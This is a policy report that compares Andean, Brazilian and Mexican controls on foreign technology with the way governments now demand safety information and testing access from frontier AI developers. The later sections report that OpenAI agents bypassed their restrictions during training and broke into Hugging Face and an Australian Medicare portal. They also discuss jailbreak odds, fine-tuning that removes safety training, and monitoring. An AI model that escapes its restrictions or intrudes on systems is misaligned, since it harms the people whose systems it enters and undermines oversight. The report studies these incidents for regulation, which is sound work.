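### What Decisions 220 and 291 kept

The Andean countries replaced the code on 11 May 1987 with *Decisión 220* (Comisión del Acuerdo de Cartagena, 1987). In *Foreign Investment*, Esquirol (1988) judged that the new decision in effect gave control over foreign investment back to national legislatures. Much of the decision's text still came straight from the old code, including the ban on restrictive clauses, the duty to survey the world's technologies and the aim of strengthening members' bargaining power. Decision 291 of 21 March 1991 dropped far more of the old code.

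| Rule | Decision 24, 1970 | Decision 220, 1987 | Decision 291, 1991 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology contracts | Approval and registration | Examination, with approval and registration where applicable | Registration, with an evaluation of the technology's contribution |
| Restrictive clauses | Forbidden, with exceptions | Forbidden, with exceptions | Members "may bear in mind" a list; export bans still refused |
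| Royalties from a subsidiary to its parent | Barred | Possible case by case | Possible case by case |
| Know-how as a capital contribution | No | No | If national law allows it |
| Profits sent abroad each year | Up to 14% of the investment | 20%, or more if the government agrees | No common limit |
| Sale of 51% to local investors | Within 15 or 20 years | Within 30 or 37 years, only for companies that want regional tariffs | No longer required |

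Decision 220 had already loosened the rules substantially in 1987. A foreign company that signed an agreement under it in Lima had until 2017 to sell its majority stake, and a company that did not want the regional tariff preferences did not have to sell. From 1991, companies with such agreements could ask the national agency to cancel them.

The English text of Decision 291 published by WIPO, the UN's intellectual property agency, still requires firms to register technology contracts with a national agency. Each contract must name the parties, the methods of transfer, the price of each element and the duration. The agency must still estimate what the technology contributes, using nearly the same test as Article 18 of Decision 24. Contracts still may not ban exports except in special cases, and may never ban them within the region.

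So the Andean governments kept the registration requirement and the hardest test, but gave up most of the power that had made the test matter. An agency that finds a royalty excessive has much less bargaining power when it need only "bear in mind" what the contract requires about tied inputs. Registration may have lasted because it is little burden on firms and gives tax and exchange officials a record of what the country pays for technology.

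### The end of easy loans

In the 1960s, direct investment by companies made up more than half of the private capital that flowed from rich countries to poor ones. By the late 1970s it was barely a quarter of a much larger flow, according to *ANCOM* (Wiesner 1993), and bank loans and export credits made up most of the rest. Oil exporters had deposited their earnings with international banks after the price rises of 1973–74, and the banks were looking for borrowers. A government that could borrow from them did not have to please a foreign manufacturer to get dollars, so it could risk losing one. The screening agencies did most of their bargaining in those years.

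Mexico announced in August 1982 that it could not pay its foreign debts, and banks soon cut their lending to most of the region. Governments then turned back to direct investment, which carries no repayment schedule. The debt crisis explains much of the timing of the Andean and Mexican reforms, but Chile and Argentina had loosened their rules before it began. Chile passed Decree Law 600 in 1974, and in 1981 Argentina confined its approval rule to contracts between subsidiaries and their foreign owners. Both countries had military governments that had already adopted free-market economics.

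A shortage of dollars can also lead governments to tighten controls. Colombia created its royalty controls in 1967 because it was short of foreign exchange, and the regional debt crisis gave governments another strong reason to ration payments abroad. They chose instead to attract new money, and their ideas as well as their finances influenced that choice.

Dependency theory had lost much of its following by then. Armstrong, an unfriendly critic, thought it had prevailed for almost a decade because it coincided with rising oil prices and a wave of Third World nationalism, and because it let leaders blame foreigners for problems that would have been painful to fix at home. The export bans and inflated ingredient prices that the theory's defenders would point to were real, but by the 1980s people had other things to blame. Protected industries had high costs and exported little, so they could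 not earn the dollars that the banks were now demanding.

The preambles of the Andean codes record the change in doctrine. In 1970 and again in 1987, the governments declared that they wanted a stronger position against suppliers of capital and technology. Decision 291 instead quotes the Andean presidents, who praised "economic rationality grounded in private initiative" at their November 1990 meeting in La Paz. The rules had begun to loosen before governments stopped using the old language, which suggests that the need for money came before the change in doctrine.

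Mexico's industrial property law of June 1991 repealed the 1982 technology statute, ending the registry's power to refuse a contract. It also set patent terms at 20 years, twice what Mexico had allowed in 1976. Free trade talks with the United States and Canada also opened in June 1991. Brazil's INPI describes the loosening of its own rules after 1990 as part of a wider government reform, intended to encourage research and bring in more foreign technology.

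Wiesner doubted that the Andean reforms had gone far enough. World direct investment rose from about $47 billion in 1985 to $132 billion in 1989, while developing countries' share fell from 24% to 13%. Wiesner blamed this fall on the surviving influence of Carlos Calvo, an Argentine jurist who argued in 1868 that foreigners should have no more rights than nationals and should take their disputes to local courts. But the amount invested in developing countries still rose, from roughly $11 billion to $17 billion. The figures also cover all developing countries and end two years before Decision 291, so they are poor evidence of what the Andean reforms achieved.

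### Tariff threats against Brazil

Section 301 of the US Trade Act of 1974 lets the American government retaliate against foreign trade practices it finds unfair. By 1984 these included failing to give "adequate and effective" protection to American intellectual property (Kransdorf 1987, *Intellectual Property, Trade, and Technology Transfer Law*). South Korea agreed to rewrite its intellectual property laws extensively after a Section 301 investigation.

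President Ronald Reagan announced a Section 301 case against Brazil's computer policy in September 1985. The complaint covered the market reserve, the limits on foreign investment in the industry and the lack of copyright protection for software. The reserve was still in place after two years of talks.

The dispute came to a head over MS-DOS, Microsoft's operating system for personal computers. In 1987 Brazil's Special Informatics Secretariat refused to let Brazilian manufacturers license it. Officials rejected foreign software when a local equivalent existed, and a Brazilian company, Scopus, already sold a compatible program called Sisne. Microsoft regarded Sisne as a copy, while the secretariat saw it as the sort of local product that the market reserve was meant to encourage. Few manufacturers would have bought Sisne if they could have licensed MS-DOS.

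In November 1987 Reagan said he would raise tariffs on about $105 million of Brazilian exports a year. Brazil passed a software law in December that gave programs copyright protection, and in January officials accepted a newer version of MS-DOS, for which they found no Brazilian equivalent. Washington shelved the tariffs in 1988 and closed the case in 1989.

The $105 million was between 1% and 2% of Brazil's exports to the United States. But the tariffs would have fallen on exporters outside the computer industry, who had gained nothing from the reserve and so had reason to press their government for a settlement. The United States also threatened tariffs over drug patents, and this time imposed them, at 100% on about $39 million of Brazilian goods in October 1988. It lifted them in 1990, after Fernando Collor's new government promised a patent law, which Brazil enacted in 1996.

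The pressure changed Brazil's treatment of software within months and probably brought the patent law forward by some years. It did not end the market reserve, which lasted until its eight-year legal term ran out in 1992.

According to Kransdorf, the United States had taken no action against Mexico by 1987, although American critics objected strongly to its patent law. Mexico amended that law with effect from January 1987 but kept its technology controls for another four years, repealing them when it wanted a trade agreement. The prospect of better access to the American market may have influenced Mexico more than the threat of losing access influenced Brazil. The United States opened another Section 301 case against Brazil in 2025.

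### The code that failed and the treaty that passed

Developing countries had hoped to make their rules international. From 1978 to 1985, governments negotiated a code of conduct on technology transfer through UNCTAD, but they never agreed on one. Under such a code, a licensor that disliked Peru's terms would have faced similar ones in Nigeria and the Philippines.

Developing and industrial countries could not agree on what made a clause objectionable. Developing countries wanted to forbid listed practices, as Decision 24 did, because those practices held back the buyer's development. Industrial countries preferred a test from competition law, under which a clause is objectionable if it unreasonably restrains trade. Most clauses between a parent and its subsidiary would pass that test, since the two do not normally compete. The sides also disagreed over whether the code should be binding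 and which country's law should govern disputes.

Kransdorf wrote that the draft expressed developing countries' wish to obtain technology "on a non-profit basis". That is unfair to the Latin American laws behind it, which let independent licensors earn royalties and left officials to argue over the amount. But it shows how the proposal looked in the countries whose companies owned the technology. Those countries had little to gain from the code, and no developing country could offer them enough to make them sign it. The conference ended in 1985 without an agreed text.

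The next year, the United States got intellectual property onto the agenda for a new round of world trade talks, which opened in Uruguay. There it could offer something in exchange, since poorer countries wanted to sell more textiles and farm products. The talks produced the Agreement on Trade-Related Aspects of Intellectual Property Rights (TRIPS), which took effect with the World Trade Organization in January 1995. Members must grant patents for at least 20 years in nearly all fields of technology and protect trade secrets, though poorer members had extra time to comply. If a member loses a case for breaking the rules, the others may retaliate with trade sanctions.

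TRIPS cannot have caused reforms that governments had completed by 1991, although they knew that something like it might be coming. But it makes parts of the old system hard to restore. A ten-year patent, such as Mexico granted in 1976, would now break the agreement. Governments have more freedom over licensing. Article 40 lets them act against abusive terms, and its examples include clauses that require the buyer to give its improvements exclusively to the licensor. No article forbids governments to register contracts, but a registry that refused them as freely as Mexico's did in 1975 would be harder to defend, because Article 28 gives patent owners the right to conclude licences.

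### After the controls went

If foreign companies had been withholding technology, as critics of the regimes argued, more of it should have arrived once the rules changed. The best-known test is *Do Stronger Intellectual Property Rights Increase International Technology Transfer?* (2006), by Lee Branstetter, Raymond Fisman and Fritz Foley. They studied sixteen countries that strengthened their patent laws between 1982 and 1999, including Argentina, Brazil, Chile, Colombia, Mexico and Venezuela. They followed the subsidiaries of American multinationals before and after each reform. Because the reforms came in different years, they could allow for trends that affected every country at once.

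After a reform, subsidiaries paid their American parents more in royalties and spent more on research. The increases came mainly from companies that had already relied heavily on patents in the United States, which had the most to gain from better protection. Foreigners also applied for more patents in the reforming countries. This pattern supports the critics, since a general economic recovery would not obviously favour the companies that used patents most.

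For the Latin American regimes, however, royalties are an awkward measure. Suppose a Brazilian subsidiary with $10 million in sales paid its parent no patent royalties in 1991, because the law forbade it, and 3% of sales in 1992. The accounts would show $300,000 of new payments even if the parent had sent no new technical drawings. The payment might also be profit that the parent had previously taken by charging the subsidiary more for ingredients. Mexico ended its royalty controls and strengthened patents in the same law, so researchers cannot use timing to separate the two effects there. The rise in research spending is harder to explain as bookkeeping and deserves more weight.

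The study also follows only the subsidiaries of American companies. Locally owned firms, such as a Colombian drug maker or a Mexican parts supplier, had the most to gain from officials who could reject export bans in technology contracts. Figures on payments within multinationals cannot show whether these firms got better technology after 1991 or just paid more for it.

Brazil kept its registry, but INPI stopped examining royalty rates and similar commercial terms in 2017, leaving tax and exchange questions to other agencies. Until 11 July 2023, it still refused to recognize temporary licenses of know-how. Campos Thomaz's *INPI Amends Regulations on Technology Contracts*, a law firm's note to clients, traces the change to a seminar in November 2022, where licensing professionals and the International Chamber of Commerce's Brazilian branch complained to the agency. INPI also dropped some formalities,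 such as initials on every page and two witnesses for contracts signed in Brazil.

### Design and timing

Some of the problems came from the design. The Andean ownership rule offered companies a regional market that the governments had not yet opened, and the code depended on five countries enforcing it equally strictly when each was tempted to be slightly more lenient than the others. Better drafting could have reduced both problems by having the governments cut tariffs on an industry before they required share sales in it, and send each other copies of every contract they approved.

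Brazil's experience suggests that this would not have been enough. Its controls were national, so no neighbour could grant exceptions to them, and INPI's registration rule was tied to payments abroad and tax relief. Brazil's regime had few of the Andean code's weaknesses, yet the country loosened its controls in 1990 and 1991, at almost the same time as the Andean countries. Drafting is unlikely to explain why such different regimes failed together. The debt crisis, the new economic doctrine and the wish for access to American markets affected them all. Design had more influence on what the rules achieved while they were in force.

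Bank loans are probably the part of this history that matters most for AI. Latin American governments could be strict with foreign companies while banks were lending them dollars, and most relaxed the rules after the lending stopped. A country can likewise be strict with a frontier AI developer if its firms can switch to a rival developer or to an open-weight model that is nearly as good. If those alternatives fall behind, the same terms will hurt its firms more and be harder for the government to defend.

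## Demanding safety information from frontier developers

A government that asks a frontier developer for safety information gets the developer's own account of its product rather than a signed contract. The European Union has gone furthest in making this disclosure a legal duty through the AI Act, which it adopted in 2024 and has brought into force in stages.

### What developers must write down

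The Act calls developers "providers". Under Article 53, a provider that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market must keep a technical file on the model's design, size, training data, computing power, energy use and testing. It must give the file to the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement unit, on request. It must also write a shorter file for firms that build products on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

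A provider based outside the EU has to appoint a representative in the EU, who keeps a copy of the technical file for ten years. Latin American registries could get such documents from the local licensee, but a firm that rents a model through an interface does not have them.

Article 55 adds duties for models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Fortune (2026) quoted the Commission's list of such risks, which includes chemical, biological and nuclear incidents, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Developers must test these models, partly by attacking them, and must assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

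Independent experts worked out the details in a voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025. A developer that signs its safety chapter must send the AI Office a Model Report by the time it releases a model. The report describes the model, its tests and its safeguards, and explains why the developer judged the remaining risk acceptable and what would change that judgement. It must include at least five randomly chosen examples of the model's behaviour from each relevant test. The developer may not black out passages unless its own country's national security law requires it. Developers that do not sign, as Meta chose not to in 2025, must show by other means that they comply.

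The AI Office does not approve the report, so a developer, unlike a Mexican firm waiting for the registry, can file it and release the model on the same day.

### The power to ask

Article 91 of the EU AI Act lets the Commission demand any document the Act requires a developer to write, plus any further information it needs to check compliance. The request must state its purpose, a deadline and the fines for an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer. The maximum fine is 3% of yearly worldwide sales or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a developer with sales of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million.

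The same maximum applies to a breach of the safety duties themselves, so a developer gains by concealing one only if the Commission is unlikely to find out. With a one in ten chance of discovery, the €600 million fine has an expected cost of €60 million, so the Commission's ability to detect a false answer matters as much as the percentage.

Developers have had these duties since August 2025, but Tech Policy Press explained that the Commission could not investigate or fine them until 2 August 2026. Until then, it relied on developers to cooperate voluntarily. The Decoder described talks on regulators' access to new models in which OpenAI came forward and Anthropic was harder to deal with.

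### August and October

The Commission sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, and very probably sent a narrower set about the hacking incidents in October. Some reports date the first requests to October.

The August date comes from Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler is a lawyer whose firm represents foreign model providers in the EU and saw the process at first hand. Two days later, Virkkunen confirmed in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* that the Commission had used its new powers that week. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reports that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received letters. According to Euractiv, the large group had to answer questions about copyright,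 but only some developers of the most advanced models had to answer questions about safety. The Commission asked them how they stop people or AI from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outside safety advice and how they monitor use.

The letters were titled "Simple request for information". In EU competition law, a company can ignore a simple request without penalty but can be fined for a misleading answer. The AI Office seems to work in a similar way. Euractiv reported that the Commission would follow an unanswered letter with another, and that a company would risk a fine for silence only then.

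Virkkunen did not name any recipients in August. She identified OpenAI and Anthropic on 9 October, according to dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026), published that day. Inside IT's *EU will von OpenAI und Anthropic Klarheit über KI-Risiken* (2026) adds that several Chinese firms had also received binding requests. In Dublin on 14 October, Virkkunen listed the same subjects as in August, so some of the October headlines were probably about the August letters.

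According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the Commission asked how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had since changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices. The Commission also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. Stanciuc dates the request for more detail on the breaches to October.

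Both companies had told the Commission about the incidents before making them public, according to Euronext, and had handed over documents voluntarily. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026), citing the Euronews report, notes that the AI Office judged the documents insufficient. The later questions suggest that the documents left out how many other break-ins there were. A company that chooses what to volunteer will describe the break-in it has already admitted to, but has little reason to disclose others.

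By early December the Commission had not opened a formal investigation, and Stanciuc reported that the decision could slip to January. Before imposing a fine, the Commission would have to send the company its preliminary findings and consider the reply. The Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* reproduces the rules for that stage, which took effect on 10 August and cover access to the case file, confidential information and time limits.

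### Whether the Act covers a model in testing

Any investigation would have to deal with Article 2(8), which exempts research, testing and development of a model before it goes on the market. Both companies were testing their agents when the agents escaped. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity". He thinks it would be a stretch to treat an agent's escape as the company putting it into service.

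A Commission official answered that the AI Office would not enforce the Act during testing, but could do so once a model had escaped and affected the EU market. Hugging Face, the model-sharing platform that OpenAI's agents hacked, has customers in Europe. According to Bot Mutiny, which reports both sides of the dispute, the Commission compares the case to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

The virus comparison does not fit the text very well. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but the Act defines such testing as a deliberate trial to gather data, and nobody planned these break-ins. An escaped agent is also not on sale.

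Article 55 gives the Commission a better argument, because it requires developers to assess and reduce systemic risks that may come from a model's "development" as well as from its sale or use. Stanciuc's account suggests that officials may use it to treat the incidents as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The strength of this argument probably depends on whether the developer later released the model. A company that released the escaped model can hardly deny that it had to assess the risks of developing it. If the model was never released, the exemption is strongest, and a developer could keep its riskiest systems outside the Act by not selling them.

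Latin American officials had no such problem, because a licence that nobody had signed could not cost the country anything.

### Australia's plan after the Medicare breach

In June 2026 a prototype OpenAI model bypassed its restrictions during training and broke into a statistics portal run by Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It reached a section that held private files. OpenAI told the government in September, in a message to a general inbox that staff check once a day, according to The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026). The deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, said the effect on government systems had been minor but called the delay and the intrusion "completely unacceptable".

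Under the EU's Code of Practice, a developer has five days to send a first report on a serious cybersecurity breach. Australia had no equivalent duty. A government review of the breach made 18 recommendations, one of them for mandatory reporting. On 10 November Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced a plan for frontier developers. White, in *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations*, lists what they would have to do:

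- secure their models during development as well as after release;
- assess the risks;
- have independent evaluators examine the models;
- publish a safety and security framework and keep it current;
- report incidents promptly to a new AI safety regulator.

The regulator would work with the country's existing AI Safety Institute and could impose "significant" penalties. These duties were proposals when Albanese announced them, and such penalties need an act of Parliament.

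The plan covers development, so if Parliament passes it in that form, a company could not object that its model was only in testing. This improves on the EU's text for the kind of incident that prompted the plan. It is also harder to enforce, since Australia would be asking about experiments in California on a model that no Australian has bought. Australia can punish a refusal only if the developer also has customers or property there. OpenAI has a stake in the country through its involvement in building a large data centre outside Sydney.

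### South Korea and Brazil

South Korea's AI Basic Act had been in force since 22 January 2026 when Albanese called Australia a "first mover". The Act applies to systems whose training took at least 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU figure. Developers must assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, set up a way to handle incidents, and send the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT. Large foreign companies must appoint a local representative.

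The maximum fine is 30 million won, or roughly $20,000, and the government promised at least a year without fines. That sum is trivial for a frontier developer, so any company that complies will do so because it wants good relations with the government and with Korean customers.

In December 2024 Brazil's Senate passed an AI bill, number 2338. In 2025 the Chamber of Deputies set up a special committee to consider it but did not vote on it. The Senate's text would make developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk test them and document the risks before release. The maximum fine per violation would be 2% of a company's sales in Brazil or 50 million reais, whichever is lower. Because the percentage applies only to Brazilian sales, a foreign developer would risk far less under the bill than under EU law. In the 1970s, by contrast, INPI could stop a foreign company's royalties altogether.

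### What Californian law already makes public

An importing state can get some safety information without asking. California's Senate Bill 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, requires large developers to publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks and a report with each new model. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* compared nine laws, bills and voluntary schemes from several jurisdictions and found that all nine call for a safety framework, a risk assessment, measures to reduce the risks, and publication.

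*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026) describes California's approach as trusting developers to design their own practices and disclose the evidence, while giving public bodies the power to check it. So far the approach has relied more on trust than on checking. CSIS notes that companies may publish their frameworks in redacted form. California law also does not require outside testing, so a developer only has to say whether it used an outside evaluator. Illinois has since made outside evaluation compulsory.

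Developers' incident reports go to California's emergency services office, and the public has no right to see them. The state's law also defines reportable incidents narrowly, mainly in terms of deaths, injuries and catastrophic risk. A break-in with minor effects at a foreign health portal might not count. A government that copied California's publication duty would get documents it can already download. It would gain more by requiring developers to report incidents that affect its own territory and to hand over the passages they redact from their published documents.

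| Regime | Status | Who receives the information | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Duties since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 | AI Office | 3% of worldwide sales or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| South Korea, AI Basic Act | In force since January 2026 | Ministry of Science and ICT | 30 million won |
| Australia's plan | Proposals, November 2026 | New AI safety regulator | "Significant" |
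| Brazil, Bill 2338 | Senate approval, December 2024 | National authorities | 2% of Brazilian sales, up to 50 million reais |
| California, SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | The public; emergency services office for incidents | $1 million per violation |

### No world price for risk

Researchers who suspected that a Colombian drug factory was overpaying for an ingredient could look up what other buyers paid. Those prices came from someone other than the seller, while most figures in a safety record come from the developer.

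A developer might truthfully report that its model refused 99.5% of dangerous requests in a test. But someone who tries 200 different wordings, each with an independent 0.5% chance of success, will get through at least once with a probability of 1 − 0.995²⁰⁰, or about 63%. How reassuring the 99.5% is depends on who wrote the requests, how hard they tried and how many attempts a real attacker would get. The developer can choose to report whichever accurate figure looks best.

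An honestly reported record may also be weaker evidence of safety than it seems. If a developer has run 3,000 tests without an escape, the true escape rate could still be as high as one in 1,000, because the upper end of the 95% confidence interval is about three divided by the number of tests. At that rate, a developer that ran 100,000 tests a year would have about 100 escapes.

Uuk summarises an open letter to EU leaders from three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers. The signatories made the same complaint about the AI Act, that its most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves. They asked the EU to build the capacity to verify developers' claims, such as those about computing power and test results.

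Regulators have some ways to check what developers report. The random samples in a Model Report let officials see what the model did, not just a score, although the developer draws the sample. Victims have their own evidence. Hugging Face, for example, did not need OpenAI's permission to examine its own systems. Employees know what a report left out. According to Mätzler, the AI Office has opened a channel for whistleblowers, another for companies that build on the models, and a complaint tool.

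Governments can also compare what a developer tells each of them, as Mexican officials did when they asked what a supplier charged elsewhere. On 14 October the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) demanded documents on safety incidents from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to an Axios report that Bot Mutiny summarised. If Brussels, Washington and Canberra each held an account of the same break-in, they could ask about any differences. But the FTC has to protect companies' secrets, which limits what it can share. An importing state could avoid this limit by requiring developers to file copies of whatever they have given other regulators. This would take developers little work, and a small state would not need to write its own questionnaire.

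Brussels has more staff for each file than the old registries had. Pisonero Hernández reported that about 40 of the AI Office's 140 employees work on safety, and the European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026) announced a Scientific Panel of 60 outside experts to advise them. The world has far fewer frontier developers than Mexico had licences, so the AI Office can spend weeks on a single company's answers. Under Article 92, its staff can also test the model themselves, which is probably the closest thing a regulator has to a world price for checking a company's claims.

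### Why developers hold information back

A leaked Model Report could show attackers which safeguards fail and how, whereas a leaked licence would have embarrassed a paint maker and perhaps helped its competitors. Governments therefore have good reason to protect these reports. But the risk of leaks also gives developers a credible argument for disclosing less than they could, and an official who has not seen an omitted passage cannot easily judge whether it was dangerous or merely embarrassing.

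Legal risk also discourages openness, because a company facing a lawsuit will want its lawyers to review everything it sends to a regulator. A non-profit, for example, has sued OpenAI in San Francisco over the Hugging Face break-in, and OpenAI calls the case completely without merit.

The European Commission says the Scientific Panel discussed loss-of-control incidents at a special meeting on 9 October. Bot Mutiny's summary of the Euronews report says that the experts were worried about weak security and safety practices at the leading laboratories, and that many incidents may go unreported.

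Reporting rules can make this worse if officials only count incidents. A high royalty in a Colombian contract was bad for the country, but a long list of incidents may come from either a careless developer or one that monitors its agents closely and records everything. If a regulator opens an investigation whenever the list gets long, developers will learn to monitor their agents less closely. The regulator would do better to punish late or missing reports more heavily than incidents reported on time, and Australia's experience with OpenAI's three-month delay supports this approach.

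### Whether a state can refuse entry

Under Article 93 the Commission can order a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. One firm lost a supplier when Colombia's committee rejected a licence, but withdrawing a widely used model would force every European business that has built on it to find another, and many would blame the EU. Developers are therefore unlikely to expect withdrawal for anything short of a disaster. The threat of withdrawal is more credible for a new model, on which nobody yet depends, but the EU does not require approval before release. Withdrawing an open-weight model is barely possible.

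Banning sales would also not have prevented the harm that started this dispute. When Latin American officials rejected an overpriced licence, they prevented the overpayment. But OpenAI's prototype broke into the Medicare portal during training, before anyone could buy it, so banning its sale in Australia would have made no difference. Virkkunen said in October that a company that calls its own system very dangerous should not put it on the market, but that would not have prevented the break-in either.

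A fine on worldwide sales is a better threat in such cases, since it costs the developer money without taking a product away from local users. The EU can make that threat because few developers would give up its market to avoid the fine. If South Korea or Brazil copied the EU's 3% rule, a developer might decide that leaving was cheaper than paying.

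## Demanding access to test models

A government that doubts a developer's safety record can start testing the model with an ordinary account. An official in Lima could ask a chatbot 500 times for help with breaking into a hospital's computers and count the refusals. If the chatbot refused every time, the official would not know why. The model may not know how to do it, it may know but refuse because of its training, or a separate filter may have blocked the requests before the model processed them. The reason matters because an attacker can sometimes get around a refusal or a filter, but cannot extract knowledge the model lacks.

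To tell these cases apart, the official needs more access than a customer gets, and either the developer has to agree to it or a law has to require it.

### What each kind of access can show

Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) wrote *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a London defence think tank, after workshops and consultations with 39 experts. The paper describes three levels of access. With black-box access, a tester sends requests and reads the answers. Grey-box access adds a partial view of the model's workings and usually permission to fine-tune the model, which means training it further on the tester's own examples. White-box access includes the weights, the training data, the developer's internal documents and the activations, which are the numbers that pass through the network as it runs.

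Google supported the project, and the three left out testing by government regulators, so their account of what each level of access reveals is more useful to an importing state than their view of who should get it. Two other kinds of access matter to a state: a version of the model with its safeguards switched off, and a place for its staff to work inside the company.

| Access | RUSI level | What a tester can establish | What stays unknown |
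|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary queries | Black-box | That the product can fail in a particular way | Whether the model lacks an ability or refuses to use it |
| Queries without safeguards | None | What the model does when nothing stops it | Whether the product's filters would hold |
| Fine-tuning | Grey-box | How easily someone could train the refusals away | What a richer or more skilled team could bring out |
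| Raw reasoning traces | Grey-box | Why the model acted as it did, so far as it wrote this down | Anything that influenced the answer without appearing in the text |
| Weights and activations | Mostly white-box | What happens inside the network during an answer | What much of that activity means |
| On-site work with staff | None | How the company trains, monitors and uses the model | Whatever the staff do not know or do not show |

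Ordinary queries are better at proving danger than safety. One working answer about the hospital shows that the product can fail, whatever the developer claims in its report. Many refusals prove much less, because testers can try only a few of the possible wordings, usually the ones that occur to them.

With the safeguards off, the official can find out whether the model is able to break in, and so how much depends on the filter. If the model lacks that ability, the filter's strength hardly matters for this purpose. The EU's Code of Practice commits the developers that signed it to give outside evaluators versions with the safeguards off where appropriate.

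Testers can fine-tune a model to see what a thief could do with a stolen copy. Hurel and colleagues cite research in which a small amount of extra training undid the safety training of Meta's Llama 2 chat model. Fine-tuning can also bring out abilities that a model does not show in ordinary answers, although a tester who fails to find one may have used poor training examples.

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a tester who reads the raw text can find that a model gave a harmless answer for a worrying reason. Customers often see only a summary of this text. Models do not write down everything that affects their answers, which is one reason to study their activations as well.

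Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues for on-site work. Apollo, a company that tests whether models secretly pursue goals of their own, points out that outsiders have usually tested the final version of a model shortly before release. The agents that hacked Hugging Face did so much earlier in development, so such a test could not have caught them. Some risks also depend on whether a company monitors all its internal uses of a model and how it responds to alarms, which nobody can learn by questioning the model. Apollo wants the on-site role for itself, but its point about timing also applies to the Medicare break-in, which happened during training.

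### Article 92 and the weights

The current text of the EU AI Act, on the European Commission's *Article 92* page, allows the AI Office to evaluate general-purpose models. The office may evaluate a model to check whether its developer is complying with the Act, if the documents the office obtained under Article 91 are insufficient. It may also do so to investigate a systemic risk, in particular after a formal alert from the Scientific Panel. The office must consult the AI Board, on which the member states sit. Its request for access must state the legal basis, the reasons, a deadline and the fines for refusing.

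The Commission may ask for access through the model's programming interface or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". Because weights are produced by training and not written by engineers as source code is, a developer could have argued that this wording did not cover them.

By contrast, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which sets out the procedure, explicitly lists the weights, along with source code, the computers that host the model, and the ability to inspect and change the system's state while a tester is using it. The Commission may ask for every level of access that the developer's own employees have.

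A developer could still challenge this in court, because an implementing regulation fills in the details of a law and cannot add powers to it. The Commission would probably have the better argument, since "including" normally introduces an example and "appropriate technical means" is broad. Proportionality would be harder for it to show. The access must suit the purpose of the evaluation, so officials who ask for weights should be able to explain why queries or fine-tuning would not answer their question. The regulation also refers to access to the weights without saying that the developer must hand over a copy.

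Another rule lets the Commission make the developer switch off any logging that would record the officials' tests. This keeps the developer from reading the questions and preparing the model for them. But Hurel and colleagues recommend logging and reviewing every evaluator's session as a defence against theft. A reasonable compromise would be for a third party to keep the logs sealed unless something leaks.

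If testing reveals an apparent breach and the danger is urgent, the Commission can keep a model off the market as an interim measure before it opens formal proceedings. This gives developers a reason to be wary of the testers. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* reports that the companies are reluctant to give the AI Office access because it is a regulator, and that the Code of Practice promises "appropriate access" without defining it. The Commission's publicly known requests to OpenAI and Anthropic up to early December asked for information, so nobody has yet seen how a developer responds to a demand under Article 92.

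### Testing by consent in Britain

The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute, founded in November 2023, has no power to fine a developer or demand access to a model. Developers voluntarily let it test their models before release. Hurel and colleagues report that it assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that its pre-release tests have found dozens of vulnerabilities.

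It is more useful for a government to find a flaw before release than afterwards, but the EU's power gives the Commission no routine right to look for flaws before release. Access that depends on a company's consent, however, can end without notice. Anthropic bypassed the British testers for the first time in early September 2026, when it brought out Claude Mythos 5.1 without sending them the model (Jones 2026, *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*). Later that month, there were reports that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic would let the institute test its new models (Kelly 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*), and Washington asked that American officials go first (Stan 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). The institute regained access after 17 days.

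Britain could do little during those 17 days except complain. Unlike most importing states, though, it had a team whose findings developers found useful. Free expert testing from the institute gives developers a continuing reason to cooperate that does not depend on law. A state without skilled testers would have nothing to offer in return for access.

### Evaluators inside the companies

In late 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI began letting outsiders work inside the companies. The best known is METR, an American non-profit that measures what AI models can do and how risky they are.

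METR had already reviewed Anthropic's 2025 pilot risk report using internal documents, written answers to its questions and interviews with key staff. When it reviewed the February 2026 risk report, it used answers to more than two dozen questions and a version containing five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public one. Colombia's royalty committee had little means of checking like this, though METR still depended on Anthropic to choose the documents.

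Anthropic then announced, in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), that it had given six METR staff nearly the same access as an employee. The company compared them to the examiners regulators station inside banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

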